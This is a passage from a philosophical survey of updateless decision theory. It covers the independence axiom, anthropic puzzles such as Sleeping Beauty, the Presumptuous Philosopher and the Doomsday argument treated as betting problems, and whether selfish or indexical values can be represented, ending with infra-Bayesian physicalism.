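An ordinary agent might acquire a utility function by making its choices consistent and then turn itself into an updateless agent. Nesov thought it would then lose its reason for having the function. To keep that reason, it would have to keep imagining the many separate situations that it no longer treats separately under UDT. Another participant supported him, arguing that with a fixed prior, choosing a policy amounts to choosing the prizes in a single lottery, and that it is unclear why rationality should require that choice to fit preferences about lotteries with different probabilities.

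One reply was that an updateless agent must already satisfy independence, since otherwise it would go back on its plans. The Allais paradox, from 1953, shows why someone might think so. Most people prefer €1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. In both pairs the options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is €1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part shouldn't affect the choice.

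The second choice can be split into two stages. A draw leaves the player with nothing 89% of the time, and otherwise lets her choose between €1 million and a 10/11 chance of €5 million. Before the draw, she plans to gamble. If she gets to choose and considers only what can still happen, she may prefer the certain million. Someone could charge her a small fee before the draw to set up the gamble and another afterwards to cancel it.

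She can avoid the second fee by keeping to her plan. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that independence follows if agents carry out their plans and base each choice only on what is still possible. An agent that carries out its plans but rejects the second condition can violate independence without losing money in this way. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that updateless agents do much the same, and they clearly reject the second condition when they pay Omega after losing the toss.

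Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that the post hadn't dealt with the case against resolute choice. Critics say that a player who sticks to the gamble either acts against her present preference for the certain million or has changed her preferences to fit the plan. The post's author replied that the player never had a separate preference at the second stage, because she cared about the whole sequence all along. An updateless agent can truthfully say this, but most people probably can't, which may be why paying Omega feels like a sacrifice.

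Nesov's claim that one choice can't be inconsistent is harder to assess. Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* assumes a rule that covers every logically possible finite decision tree, not only the ones an agent will face. A defender of expected utility could say that preferences also cover choices the agent will never face. An updateless agent may choose only once, but it could still have views about policies that nobody will offer it, just as Dreier thought Maurice could compare holidays he would never have to choose between, and those views might conflict. But showing that they must satisfy independence would still require Hammond's second condition, which updateless agents reject.

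Garrabrant himself claimed only that rational agents don't need utility functions, so they may still have them. An agent with 20 possible inputs and two possible outputs has more than a million policies, and without some simpler preferences to calculate from, it would have to rank them all directly. With a prior and a utility for each history, it can compute the ranking. This makes a utility function convenient, but it doesn't show that rationality requires one.

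## When beliefs about one's own existence become values

An updateless agent doesn't revise its prior after any observation, including the observation that it exists. Many philosophers think people can learn something from the fact that they exist, and they call the study of this anthropic reasoning. Puzzles in this field first led Dai to UDT, and he claims that UDT turns them into ethical problems. The agent decides how much weight to give everyone in a crowded world, rather than how likely that world is. If he is right, a good argument about probability might also show which values an agent ought to have.

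Most of the debate is between two rules. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a person's existence favours hypotheses with more observers. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024; EDT is evidential decision theory) makes this more precise by counting only observers with the same evidence as the person reasoning. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people reason as if they had been randomly selected from the actual observers in some reference class, so their existence doesn't favour a hypothesis merely because it has more observers.

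### A dollar each or a death

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher to argue that SIA justifies too much confidence in theories that imply more observers. In the thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two. T1 implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies one with a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence favours neither, and a simple experiment would refute one of them. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother with the experiment, because T2 implies a trillion times more observers and so, by SIA, is a trillion times more likely.

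Dai turned the case into a decision about whether to pay a dollar for the experiment. Anyone who skips it relies on T2 to build a power plant, which will blow up and kill someone if T1 is true. Suppose that every observer faces this choice and that all of them run the same decision algorithm. Let N be the number of observers under T1, and let D be the amount of money whose loss the agent considers as bad as a death.

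| Policy | Total loss if T1 is true | Total loss if T2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Run the experiment | $1 × N | $1 × N × 10^12 |
| Skip it | D × N | 0 |

An updateless agent gives each theory its prior weight of ½. If it adds up everyone's losses, the experiment costs ½ × N × (10^12 + 1) and skipping it costs ½ × N × D. The agent therefore skips the experiment if D is less than about a trillion dollars.

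An updating agent who accepts SIA considers only her own dollar and her own power plant, but gives T1 a probability of just 1/(10^12 + 1). Skipping the experiment has an expected cost of D/(10^12 + 1), and running it costs $1. She therefore skips it under exactly the same condition as the updateless agent, whose calculation applies the factor of a trillion to the costs instead of the probabilities.

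If D is $10 million, both agents skip the experiment. An updateless agent that averages the losses in each world instead of adding them expects to lose $1 by running the experiment and $5 million by skipping it, so it runs the experiment. An updating agent that accepts SSA and considers the two theories equally likely also runs it. UDT allows an agent to either add or average the losses.

Dai compared this choice to Yudkowsky's puzzle about whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an enormous number of people. For every person who dies because the experiment is skipped, a trillion people each save a dollar. Someone who thinks no number of small losses can be as bad as a death will run the experiment, however many observers T2 implies.

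These sums depend on how many people face the choice, which may differ from how many people exist. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that if each universe contains only one presumptuous philosopher, she has no reason to favour the larger universe. Someone like her is more likely to exist there, but any given observer is less likely to be her, and the two effects cancel. For an updateless agent, each universe then contains one decision and one set of consequences.

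Both methods run into trouble with an infinite list of theories. Suppose the *n*th theory has a prior probability of 1/2^*n* and implies 10^(12*n*) observers. SIA multiplies these numbers, and the products grow so fast that we can't rescale them to add up to 1. An updateless agent that adds up everyone's dollar finds that the experiment has an infinite expected cost, as in the St Petersburg game. But Armstrong notes that his own theory, a relative of UDT, works normally if the agent's utilities are bounded, whereas SIA fails whenever the expected number of observers is infinite.

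### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Armstrong calls his theory Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT) and describes it as the anthropic version of UDT. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. Under SSA, with her awakenings as the reference class, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, as she did on Sunday. Under SIA she should give it 1/3, since two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

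Armstrong asks instead what she should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell her awakenings apart, so she will buy on both days or on neither. If the price is x, a Beauty who adds up the gains from all her awakenings calculates

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2 × (1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

and buys the coupon if it costs less than £2/3. A Beauty who averages the gains calculates

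½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and buys if it costs less than £1/2. The first looks as if she believes in SIA and the second as if she believes in SSA, although both used only the fair coin's probability of 1/2. On Sunday, before any question arises about which awakening she is in, each would want to commit her later self to the same price.

Exact copies can count on making the same decision. For agents that differ, ADT uses what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking. This is an assumption about how two agents' decisions are related, and it comes true if both agents believe it. If both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma assume they will act alike, they both cooperate, which makes the assumption true. If they both assume they will act differently, they both defect, which makes it false. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises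 expected utility using ordinary probabilities.

A critic in the discussion of *Papers framing anthropic questions as decision problems* objects that ADT counts utilities instead of using probabilities, and so violates the expected utility axioms. The objection doesn't seem to apply to either Beauty here. Each assigns one utility to the whole heads world and one to the whole tails world, then adds the two, weighted by each world's chance. Neither sum includes a probability for which awakening she is in, but the axioms don't require one.

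The averaging agent's price also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she also cares about k bystanders who don't buy coupons, the break-even price is 2(1 + k)/(4 + 3k). This is 1/2 with no bystanders and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as k grows. So when there are many bystanders, an agent who averages over everyone bets almost exactly like one who adds. Armstrong compares this to a familiar complaint about SSA, that its probabilities change with the choice of reference class.

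### The Doomsday argument as a bet

SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* illustrates it with simple numbers. Suppose that about 60 billion people have been born so far, that humanity will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the ordinary evidence gives the smaller total a probability of 1%. A person picked at random is a thousand times more likely to have your exact place in the birth order if the total is 200 billion. If you reason as though you were picked at random, the probability of the smaller total rises to about 91%. If you accept SIA, it returns to 1%, because SIA favours the larger population by the same factor.

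Armstrong restates the argument as a choice between two coupons. Coupon X pays £1 if humanity survives to reach the larger total. Coupon Y pays £1 if some unrelated event happens, which has the same probability as survival. Suppose that probability is 1/2. An agent who adds up everyone's money values each coupon at 50p and doesn't mind which one she gets. An agent who averages prefers Y, because it might pay out in the small world, where a pound does a thousand times more for the average:

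- X is worth ½ × 1/(200 trillion);
- Y is worth ½ × (½ × 1/(200 trillion) + ½ × 1/(200 billion)), about 500 times as much.

Someone who assumed the second agent was adding up money would conclude that she thought survival very unlikely. *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* describes her as behaving like a total utilitarian with a "higher revealed probability of doom". But she always gave survival a probability of 1/2. Armstrong concludes that her apparent fear of doom is a quirk of average utilitarianism and gives nobody a reason to expect extinction. It doesn't show that she prefers doom either, since she doesn't care which world comes about if people would be equally happy in both.

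Katja Grace devised a doomsday argument that also works under SIA, and *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* includes it among its cases. SIA favours hypotheses on which many civilisations reach our stage. We see no sign that any of them has spread through space, so perhaps something destroys most of them later. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, a single civilisation reaches our stage and lasts. In the other, a thousand reach it and none lasts. Each civilisation can spend its resources now for a gain of 1, or save them for a gain of L if it lasts. An agent who adds up the gains of all civilisations expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 1,000 = 500.5 from spending and ½ × L from saving, so she saves only if L is more than 1,001. This time, the agent who adds up the gains is the one who seems to expect doom. *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory* again attributes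 the effect to her preferences rather than to a higher probability of doom.

### From SIA to acceptable values

Dai suggested that anyone with strong intuitions or arguments for or against SIA should expect them to have implications for their preferences in UDT. The strongest version of this thought would use SIA to rule out some utility functions:

1. SIA is correct, so Beauty should give tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes.
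2. She should therefore be willing to pay up to £2/3 for the coupon.
3. An updateless Beauty pays up to £2/3 only if she adds up the gains from both awakenings.
4. So a rational updateless agent must add, and UDT forbids utility functions that average.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. What Beauty should pay depends on whether she thinks her choice settles only the purchase she is making or settles all of her purchases, and on how she combines the gains. The table gives the highest price she would pay in each case:

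| Probability of tails | What her choice settles | If she adds | If she averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | this purchase | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | all her purchases | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | this purchase | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | all her purchases | 4/5 | 2/3 |

Three different combinations of beliefs and values lead to a price of 2/3. An agent could accept SIA and still pay only 1/2, as the third row shows. Armstrong similarly notes that an evidential agent using SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent using SIA.

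An updateless agent is always in the second row, because it chooses for every awakening at once and uses the prior instead of the probability SIA would give it. DiGiovanni says that for an evidential agent who chooses policies this way, it doesn't matter which anthropic rule shapes her beliefs. So SIA could be true without restricting an updateless agent's utility function. To restrict it, we would need another premise, such as that the agent must bet like a causal agent who accepts SIA and adds. But that premise already assumes that adding is right.

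The price of 4/5 in the last row comes from counting the second awakening twice, once in the probability and once in the gains. This double counting can lose Beauty money. DiGiovanni discusses a pair of bets adapted from the philosopher R. A. Briggs. With one choice of figures, a bet on Sunday pays $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, for an expected gain of $1.50. A second bet, offered at each awakening, loses $19 on heads and pays $6 on tails. When Beauty wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts two wins of $6, so she expects to gain about $1.67. But if she takes every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

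A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* said that Beauty can account for the extra awakening by changing her probabilities or her utilities, but mustn't do both. As noted earlier, expected utility uses only the product of the two. If probability has no other use, then whether to adopt SIA is just a choice about which of the two should reflect the extra awakening.

DiGiovanni thinks it does have another use. Dropping SIA to avoid the loss would make Beauty's belief about a coin depend on her decision theory and on whether she cares about her other awakenings, and he knows of no other subject where beliefs should work like that. In his view, whether to accept SIA depends on how likely a person was to exist in the first place, and nobody can answer that by deciding what is good. He says that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the second bet.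 If she can't, she has no reason on waking to choose as if it were still Sunday.

Yudkowsky raised a related objection in an exchange with Dai. We can use UDT to decide what to do, but not to work out what we should expect to see next, which most of us also want to know. Dai replied that an AI could still make good decisions without anticipating anything. That may be enough for a machine, but not for someone who wants to know what will happen.

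Dai's claim was more modest than the four-step argument. He offered three responses to the link between anthropics and ethics. People who are surer of their views about probability can adjust their morality, people who are surer of their morality can adjust their epistemology, and anyone who thinks the two should be kept apart can reject the approach. He said he had wavered between the first two. SIA and a person's values can therefore conflict, but neither automatically takes priority. As an example, a reader who took his side said that people who accept SIA and maximise utility are committed to taking a 50% risk of killing someone to save a dollar, which many of them will find hard to accept.

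Another reader thought the link was dangerous for that reason. It lets a strong but mistaken intuition in one field spread to the other. The reader wanted people to use intuitions to generate experiments instead of building theories on them. Dai asked what an experiment on morality would look like. The worry is reasonable, because intuitions about copying and amnesia have had little chance to prove reliable. As Armstrong notes, our ancestors never faced such situations as they evolved. But the link can also expose a mistake, if someone who felt sure of SIA finds that it requires a moral view they reject.

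A third reply was that UDT removes some errors but makes the answer depend on an unspecified "preference". Dai answered that we can still learn something about both anthropics and preference by working through the cases. The power plant example supports him, since it shows precisely which ethical question replaces the question about probability, although it leaves that ethical question unresolved.

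One participant didn't accept that the answers were a matter of preference. He argued that if people copied you repeatedly, you would observe frequencies that should settle the matter. Dai replied with a counterexample. In each round, someone makes two copies of you. All three of you guess whether you are the original, then learn the truth. A further copy of each person who guessed correctly gets a cake, and everybody except the original is then deleted. The survivor remembers having been the original every time, yet guessing "copy" wins two cakes per round instead of one. The participant protested that killing observers to change the frequency was cheating. If we count everyone who learned the truth, only a third were originals. But this requires us to decide whom to count, which the frequencies were supposed to settle.

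Dai later became less confident. In his list of UDT's open problems, he wrote that treating approaches to anthropic reasoning as preferences seems to sidestep the problem, and asked whether this was right and, if so, where the preferences come from. Part of the difficulty is that many human preferences concern what a person expects to experience. He gave the example of someone who will be tortured in an hour and could first make many copies of himself who won't be. If he makes 99 copies, only one person in a hundred is tortured, but the total is still one. That gives him a reason to make the copies if he cares about average suffering but not if he cares about total suffering, and he can't tell from his fear of the torture which he cares about.

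In the comments under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai pointed out that agents who expect their future selves to update anthropically would often do better to prevent it, so most agents would eventually have stopped updating this way. He found it strange that almost nobody would be doing it if it was correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents would have had predecessors who committed them to not updating, while he had no such predecessors. Dai granted that this might be fine. The number of agents who follow a rule is weak evidence that the rule is correct, particularly when they follow it because someone committed them to it.

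### Counting the observers in each future

An agent could rank doom and an intelligence explosion by how many observers each contains, but it wouldn't need anthropic reasoning for that. People alive today have the same evidence whichever future follows. If nobody in either future shares that evidence, SIA leaves the probabilities of doom and the explosion unchanged, and extra observers matter only as part of the outcome.

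Suppose doom would leave humanity with a total of 200 billion people and an explosion would lead to 200 trillion. Even if we could require agents to add up the values of lives, they wouldn't have to prefer the explosion, because adding doesn't determine how much each life is worth. An agent that values every life at 1 would prefer the explosion. But if an agent values the first 200 billion lives at 1 each and every later life at −1, the explosion has a total value of −199.6 trillion and doom has 200 billion. The larger the population after the explosion, the more strongly this agent prefers doom.

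An average utilitarian's ranking of two futures can depend on people whom neither future affects. In the earlier example, she preferred doom because 100 billion people had lived with an average happiness of 6, and an explosion would lower that average by adding 900 billion at 5. Suppose she learns that another 10 trillion people live elsewhere in the universe, with an average happiness of 3. If she includes them, the average is about 3.03 with doom and 3.19 with the explosion, so she now prefers the explosion. Her preference between the two futures is therefore not settled until she decides whom to include.

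Even requiring Beauty to pay £2/3 for her coupon wouldn't rule out a preference for doom. One of the agents Armstrong considers cares only about a cause, such as making paperclips, and will spend any winnings on it. Her winnings from both awakenings go to the same cause, so she adds them and pays up to £2/3. She would pay the same price whether her only cause was to bring about an intelligence explosion or to prevent one, even if preventing it meant human extinction.

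## Selfish and location-dependent values

An agent that cares only about a cause can say what it wants without mentioning itself, but most people can't, because they want things like relief from their own headache now. Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. An indexical value is one that we can't state without such a word.

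UDT can't represent these values, because its utility function evaluates world histories, and a history doesn't record which person is "me". In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai's program for the counterfactual mugging stores the agent's money in a variable called AI_balance, which determines the agent's utility. This works while there is only one AI. If a machine copied the AI halfway through, there would be two balances, and the utility function would have to specify how to combine them without information about which copy is making the decision.

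Replacing "me" with a description can change what a selfish person wants. "Give me the chocolate" could become "give the chocolate to the person with this body and these memories", but an exact copy of that person also fits the description. Adding a room number tells the copies apart, but then both want the copy in room 1 to have the chocolate, whereas each copy of a typical selfish person would want it for herself. Armstrong compares such copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but want different things because they live in different countries.

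Preferences that depend on what time it is now cause similar trouble. Parfit imagined waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or is due to have one hour of it later today. He hopes it was the ten hours, because then the pain is over. A week earlier he would have preferred the single hour. A fixed function over whole histories can't represent both preferences, because it has to rank the two operations the same way on both days.

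Dai's 2023 list of open problems in UDT begins with indexical values. He wrote that these values are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT "solves" (his quotation marks) this problem by implicitly assuming that the agent doesn't have them. He pointed out that humans do seem to have such values and asked what to do about that.

### The two rooms

Suppose a machine is about to copy a selfish agent. One resulting person will wake up in room 1 and the other in room 2, and each will see their room number. The person in room 1 can then give up 1 unit of utility so that the person in room 2 gains 10.

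| Policy | Person in room 1 | Person in room 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1 | +10 | 4.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the copying, the agent thinks it is equally likely to wake up in either room, so it values paying at ½ × (−1) + ½ × 10 = 4.5. Once it is in room 1, the 10 units will go to someone else, so it values paying at −1. The agent would therefore bind itself in advance to a policy it will reject as soon as it sees the number 1.

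Dai used a similar case in the comments under his post *Where do selfish values come from?*. An agent is copied, and one copy chooses between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before being copied, an egoist would want the copy to choose the 2 units but would expect it to take the 1, so it would want to turn itself into another kind of agent.

One could use the two rooms to argue that indexical values are irrational:

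1. Before the copying, a selfish agent would bind its later self to pay, although the person in room 1 won't want to.
2. If so, its selfish values are not reflectively consistent.
3. A rational agent's values are reflectively consistent.
4. So selfish values are irrational, and UDT is right to leave them out.

Whether the agent would bind its later self depends on whom it cares about before the copying. The figure of 4.5 applies if it regards both people equally as its possible future self. If it instead cares only about whoever has its original body, and knows that this body will wake up in room 1, then paying is worth −1 both before and after the copying, so there is no conflict. If its original body will wake up in room 2, it would like to force the person in room 1 to pay, but it regards that person as somebody else, so this preference is selfish but not inconsistent.

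The second step attributes the conflict to the agent's values, but it might come from how the agent chooses. A commenter on Dai's list suggested that other values aren't reflectively consistent either if the agent updates on its observations. Suppose Omega makes its offer to someone who cares only about a charity's income. Before the toss, she wants the charity to be committed to paying, but if she updates on seeing tails, she refuses. Her values contain no indexicals, and she can remove the conflict by choosing her policy before the toss and sticking to it.

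The selfish agent could also stick to the policy it chose before the copying, but its case differs from that of the woman who pays Omega, who still wants only money for the charity, as she always has. The person in room 1 who pays has to act as though the other person's 10 units mattered to her, and they don't once she knows which room she is in. So the commenter is right that updating can cause a conflict by itself, but a selfish agent can't remove the conflict without setting aside what it now wants.

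### Copies and impatience

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argued in reply to Dai's list that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and that you are failing to be rational to the extent that you don't. She compares this failure to hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience that makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. In both cases, versions of the same agent disagree about what is valuable. Kosoy accepts that human psychology may work this way, but thinks rational agents should be able to settle the disagreement through internal negotiation.

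This pattern fits the woman who preferred $110 in thirty-one days to $100 in thirty days, but knew she would want the $100 once it was available. Suppose she divides every sum by 1 + 0.2 × D, where D is her wait in days. Today the $100 is worth about 14.3 to her and the $110 about 15.3. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only about 91.7. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introduction on LessWrong, begins with hyperbolic discounting and presents UDT as a response to conflicting desires over time. If we call the woman irrational, it seems we should say the same of the agent facing the two rooms.

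However, the woman can become consistent and stay impatient, for example by discounting a reward by 1% for each day she has to wait. Today the $100 is worth about $74 to her and the $110 about $80.60, and on day 30 they are worth $100 and $108.90, so she prefers the $110 on both days. We can write her impatience into a utility function over histories by giving each calendar date a fixed weight. Copies that each favour themselves have no such compromise, because if we give each room a fixed weight, both copies will favour the same room.

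The woman also benefits from her own patience. If she waits on day 30, she gets the extra $10 a day later. The person in room 1 will never get the 10 units, so we can't tell her that she will be glad she paid.

It is also unclear how internal negotiation would help her. Suppose each copy had a button that cost it 1 and gave the other copy 10. Both would gain 9 if both pressed, so a selfish copy would press if it expected the other to decide the same way. But in the original case, the person in room 2 has nothing to offer her. Any bargain would have to be made before the copying, when there is only one agent and so no one to bargain with. That agent can commit to paying, and Kosoy may be right that it should. But if it didn't, the person in room 1 can agree that this was a mistake and still ask why she should pay now.

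Even if the earlier agent resolved to pay, the person in room 1 can say she has no reason to honour that resolution, because the bargain was good for an agent that might have woken up in room 2, and she woke up in room 1. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats honouring such commitments as something like "cooperating with your past self", a consideration from outside decision theory. If this is right, a person who refuses to pay may be letting her past self down, but she has correctly worked out what serves her present values. Whether she ought to cooperate resembles the question of whether to keep a promise that no longer benefits her.

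We normally defer to our later judgements because we make them with more information. The person in room 1 has learned only which of the two people she is. The earlier agent already knew that somebody would wake up there and exactly what paying would do for each person. But which of the two she is matters a great deal to a selfish person, so the usual reason for deferring doesn't clearly favour either judgement.

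Armstrong's theory relies on a principle of consistency over time, under which agents can commit themselves to future decisions. The principle makes an exception for a future copy that has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Armstrong notes that identical selfish copies have different preferences, so his principle doesn't require the person in room 1 to pay because of an earlier agent's commitment.

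People who build AI systems have a practical reason to want reflective consistency, whether or not rationality requires it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents, including several versions of UDT agents, maintain their properties over time. A machine that will rewrite its values when someone copies it is harder to trust. This is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't show that a selfish person is making a mistake.

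### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asks how to program selfishness. He lists three designs, and each behaves differently in the two rooms.

An agent can value its own perceptions, as does AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that tries to maximise the reward it receives through its inputs. Alternatively, it can have a fixed utility function over the world that includes a detailed description of the agent, or a utility function that changes as it learns. In Dai's version of this last design, the agent starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

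The table shows what paying is worth to each agent, supposing that the fixed description fits both copies and that an agent adds up the gains of everyone it cares about:

| What the agent values | Before the copying | In room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own perceptions | 4.5 | −1 |
| Anyone who fits a fixed description | 9 | 9 |
| Anyone who shares all its observations | 9 | −1 |

Only the agent with the fixed description is consistent. Dai says that people can't have started out with this design, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter replied that a goal can point to whoever has it. Similarly, a number stored on a computer can specify where to find data on that computer's disk without describing the data. This may explain how evolution could produce selfish people without giving them such a description. It also explains why copies disagree,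 since the same number on a different computer would point to different data.

Another commenter asked whether people's values are really selfish, or whether people implicitly assume that others' experiences are less real than their own. If they do assume this, their selfishness depends on a false belief, and even Hume would allow reason to correct it. But the person in room 1 could be convinced that her copy is as real as she is and still prefer to keep her 1 unit.

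Dai points out that an agent with changing values can become consistent in more than one way. An AI of this kind would freeze its values as they currently are, because that is the best way to achieve what it currently wants. A person might instead decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and rewind her values to an earlier state. What the person in room 1 does depends on which she chooses:

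- If she freezes her values now, she cares only about the person in room 1, and refuses to pay.
- If she rewinds them to just before she saw the number, she cares about both copies, and pays.
- If she rewinds them to before her first observation, she cares about everyone. She would pay to help a stranger too, and is no longer selfish.

Each choice gives her stable values that UDT can represent, because the people she cares about are now fixed. Reflective consistency therefore requires her to stop changing her values, but it doesn't determine which values she should keep. If she freezes them now, she will be reflectively consistent but will still refuse to give up 1 unit so that the person in room 2 can gain 10.

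Dai mentions that people could also keep their "irrational" decision theory because they value having one that isn't too alien. He doesn't choose between these options and says only that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

### Armstrong's selfish agents

Armstrong tried to work out what selfish agents should do in a variant of Sleeping Beauty that Bostrom devised. A machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads, or two people in separate rooms on tails. Each person can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails, but doesn't know whether anyone else exists. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* calls this the "purest and simplest" example of a non-trivial problem of its kind. Armstrong notes that nobody exists beforehand who could decide for the copies.

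In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) compared the selfish agent with one that averages the gains of its copies. If the ticket costs x, both agents have a utility of −x on heads and 1 − x on tails. He proposed an axiom that agents should make the same decision if they face the same worlds, linked decisions and utilities. By this axiom, the selfish agent should pay up to 1/2, as the averaging agent does.

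Dai then asked what a selfish person should pay for a ticket that pays 1 on heads if someone told her that she was in room 1, which is occupied however the coin lands. Armstrong calculated her answer before and after she hears this. Beforehand, she considers a policy of buying the ticket at price x if she turns out to be in room 1. On heads she would gain 1 − x. On tails she has only an even chance of being in room 1, so she expects to lose x/2. Because the coin is fair, she can add these to get 1 − 3x/2, so the policy is worthwhile at any price below 2/3. Once she knows that she is in room 1, she would lose all of x on tails. The total becomes 1 − 2x, and she pays only up to 1/2.

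Armstrong said that telling her the room number changes her utility as well as her information, and that this could leave her open to exploitation. Suppose she agrees, before she knows her room, to buy the ticket for 65 cents if she is in room 1. Once she learns she is in room 1, she values the ticket at 50 cents and sells it back for 55. She has lost 10 cents however the coin landed, and nobody in room 2 has gained anything.

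Dai had a further objection. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed, and tells one other person the opposite. You are one of the 100 and hear "heads". It seems natural that you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. But suppose you average only over the people who might be you, meaning everyone who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, they gain an average of 1 − x dollars if the coin landed heads, while the one person who heard "heads" loses x dollars if it landed tails. The two outcomes are equally likely, so by this method you should pay no more than 50 cents, as if you had heard nothing.

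Dai concluded that an agent following this rule never changes its betting odds unless its evidence rules out a possible world. If the universe is infinite and everything possible happens somewhere, no evidence will rule out a world, so the agent will never update.

Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives the right answer, since 99 of them gain 1 − x on heads and one loses x on tails. Dai answered that this wasn't the rule Armstrong had applied to the person in room 1. If she had averaged over everyone in her world, her price would have stayed at 2/3. Armstrong provisionally answered that an agent that averages only over people who heard "heads" must also consider that people are much more likely to hear it if the coin landed heads.

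This answer seems right for the 100 people, each of whom had a 99% chance of hearing the truth. It would also remove the inconsistency in the incubator case. A person is certain to be in room 1 on heads but has only an even chance of being there on tails, so her total is 1 × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2. This makes her price 2/3 both before and after she learns where she is, so nobody can exploit her in the way described above. A selfish agent therefore needn't be inconsistent when its bets affect only itself. It still has a conflict in the two-room case, because there is no probability left to correct and one copy has to pay for the other's benefit.

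By 2017, Armstrong had decided that there were two kinds of selfishness. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White. They exist together on tails, and on heads each has an even chance of being the only one. A psychologically selfish Beauty values whoever exists on heads, since that person has the same mind as she does. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about herself and gives a world without her a value of 0. For the ticket that pays on tails, they calculate:

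- psychologically selfish: ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, so she pays up to 1/2;
- physically selfish: ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x, so she pays up to 2/3.

Both want everything for themselves, but they disagree about who would have counted as themselves if the coin had landed the other way. Armstrong takes this confusion as a sign that selfishness "is not a stable concept", and thinks agents who can change their definition of it will want to. This makes selfishness harder to specify than altruism, but it doesn't show that someone who has settled on a definition is irrational.

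### Refuting a value and leaving it out

UDT fails to express the part of selfishness that depends on who the agent turns out to be, but this doesn't refute selfishness. We would need an extra premise to condemn that part, most plausibly that a person's values should be the ones she would have chosen before knowing her place in the world. Many moral philosophers find something like this attractive as a principle of fairness. But a selfish person can reject it without contradicting herself, and UDT's choice of inputs gives her no reason to accept it.

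Dai has also suggested that the problem might count against UDT. People who don't want to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging seem selfish in much the same way, because whoever loses the toss pays for a benefit that only her counterpart could have received. Dai wrote that until we understand whether selfishness is a mistake, it is hard to argue that UDT must be right about this case.

The preference for doom over a fast intelligence explosion doesn't raise this problem, because we can state it without indexicals. Suppose the copying machine copies an agent that values doom at 0 and the explosion at −1, and the person in room 1 can press a button that replaces an explosion with doom. Pressing it is worth 1 to the agent before the copying and to each copy afterwards, so none of them has reason to bind the others.

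An agent could have an indexical version of the preference. It might want any explosion to be at least fifty years away and prefer doom to one that comes sooner. In 2030 it would be content with an explosion due in 2085, but by 2075 it would choose doom to prevent that explosion. Its earlier self would want to stop it. The agent can remove this conflict by replacing "fifty years away" with a fixed date, such as 2080, but it will still prefer doom to an explosion in 2079.

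## A theory whose mathematics forbids some values

UDT's utility function leaves out selfish values, but it can still rank complete histories in any order. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory, restricts the ranking. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it to describe agents that reason about which computations the physical world runs, and published it as *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). In its original form, the theory does not let an agent value a world less because more computations run there.

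### Computations and physical states

Many models of an ideal agent, including AIXI, treat the agent and its environment as separate things that exchange actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel think such agents give their own observations too much importance. Suppose an agent sees through a camera, and someone throws a towel over it. The event "every pixel has gone black" is very simple to describe in terms of the agent's observations, so the agent takes seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever this happens. An agent that started from physics would find the hypothesis absurdly contrived, because a camera is a complicated object with no special role in physics.

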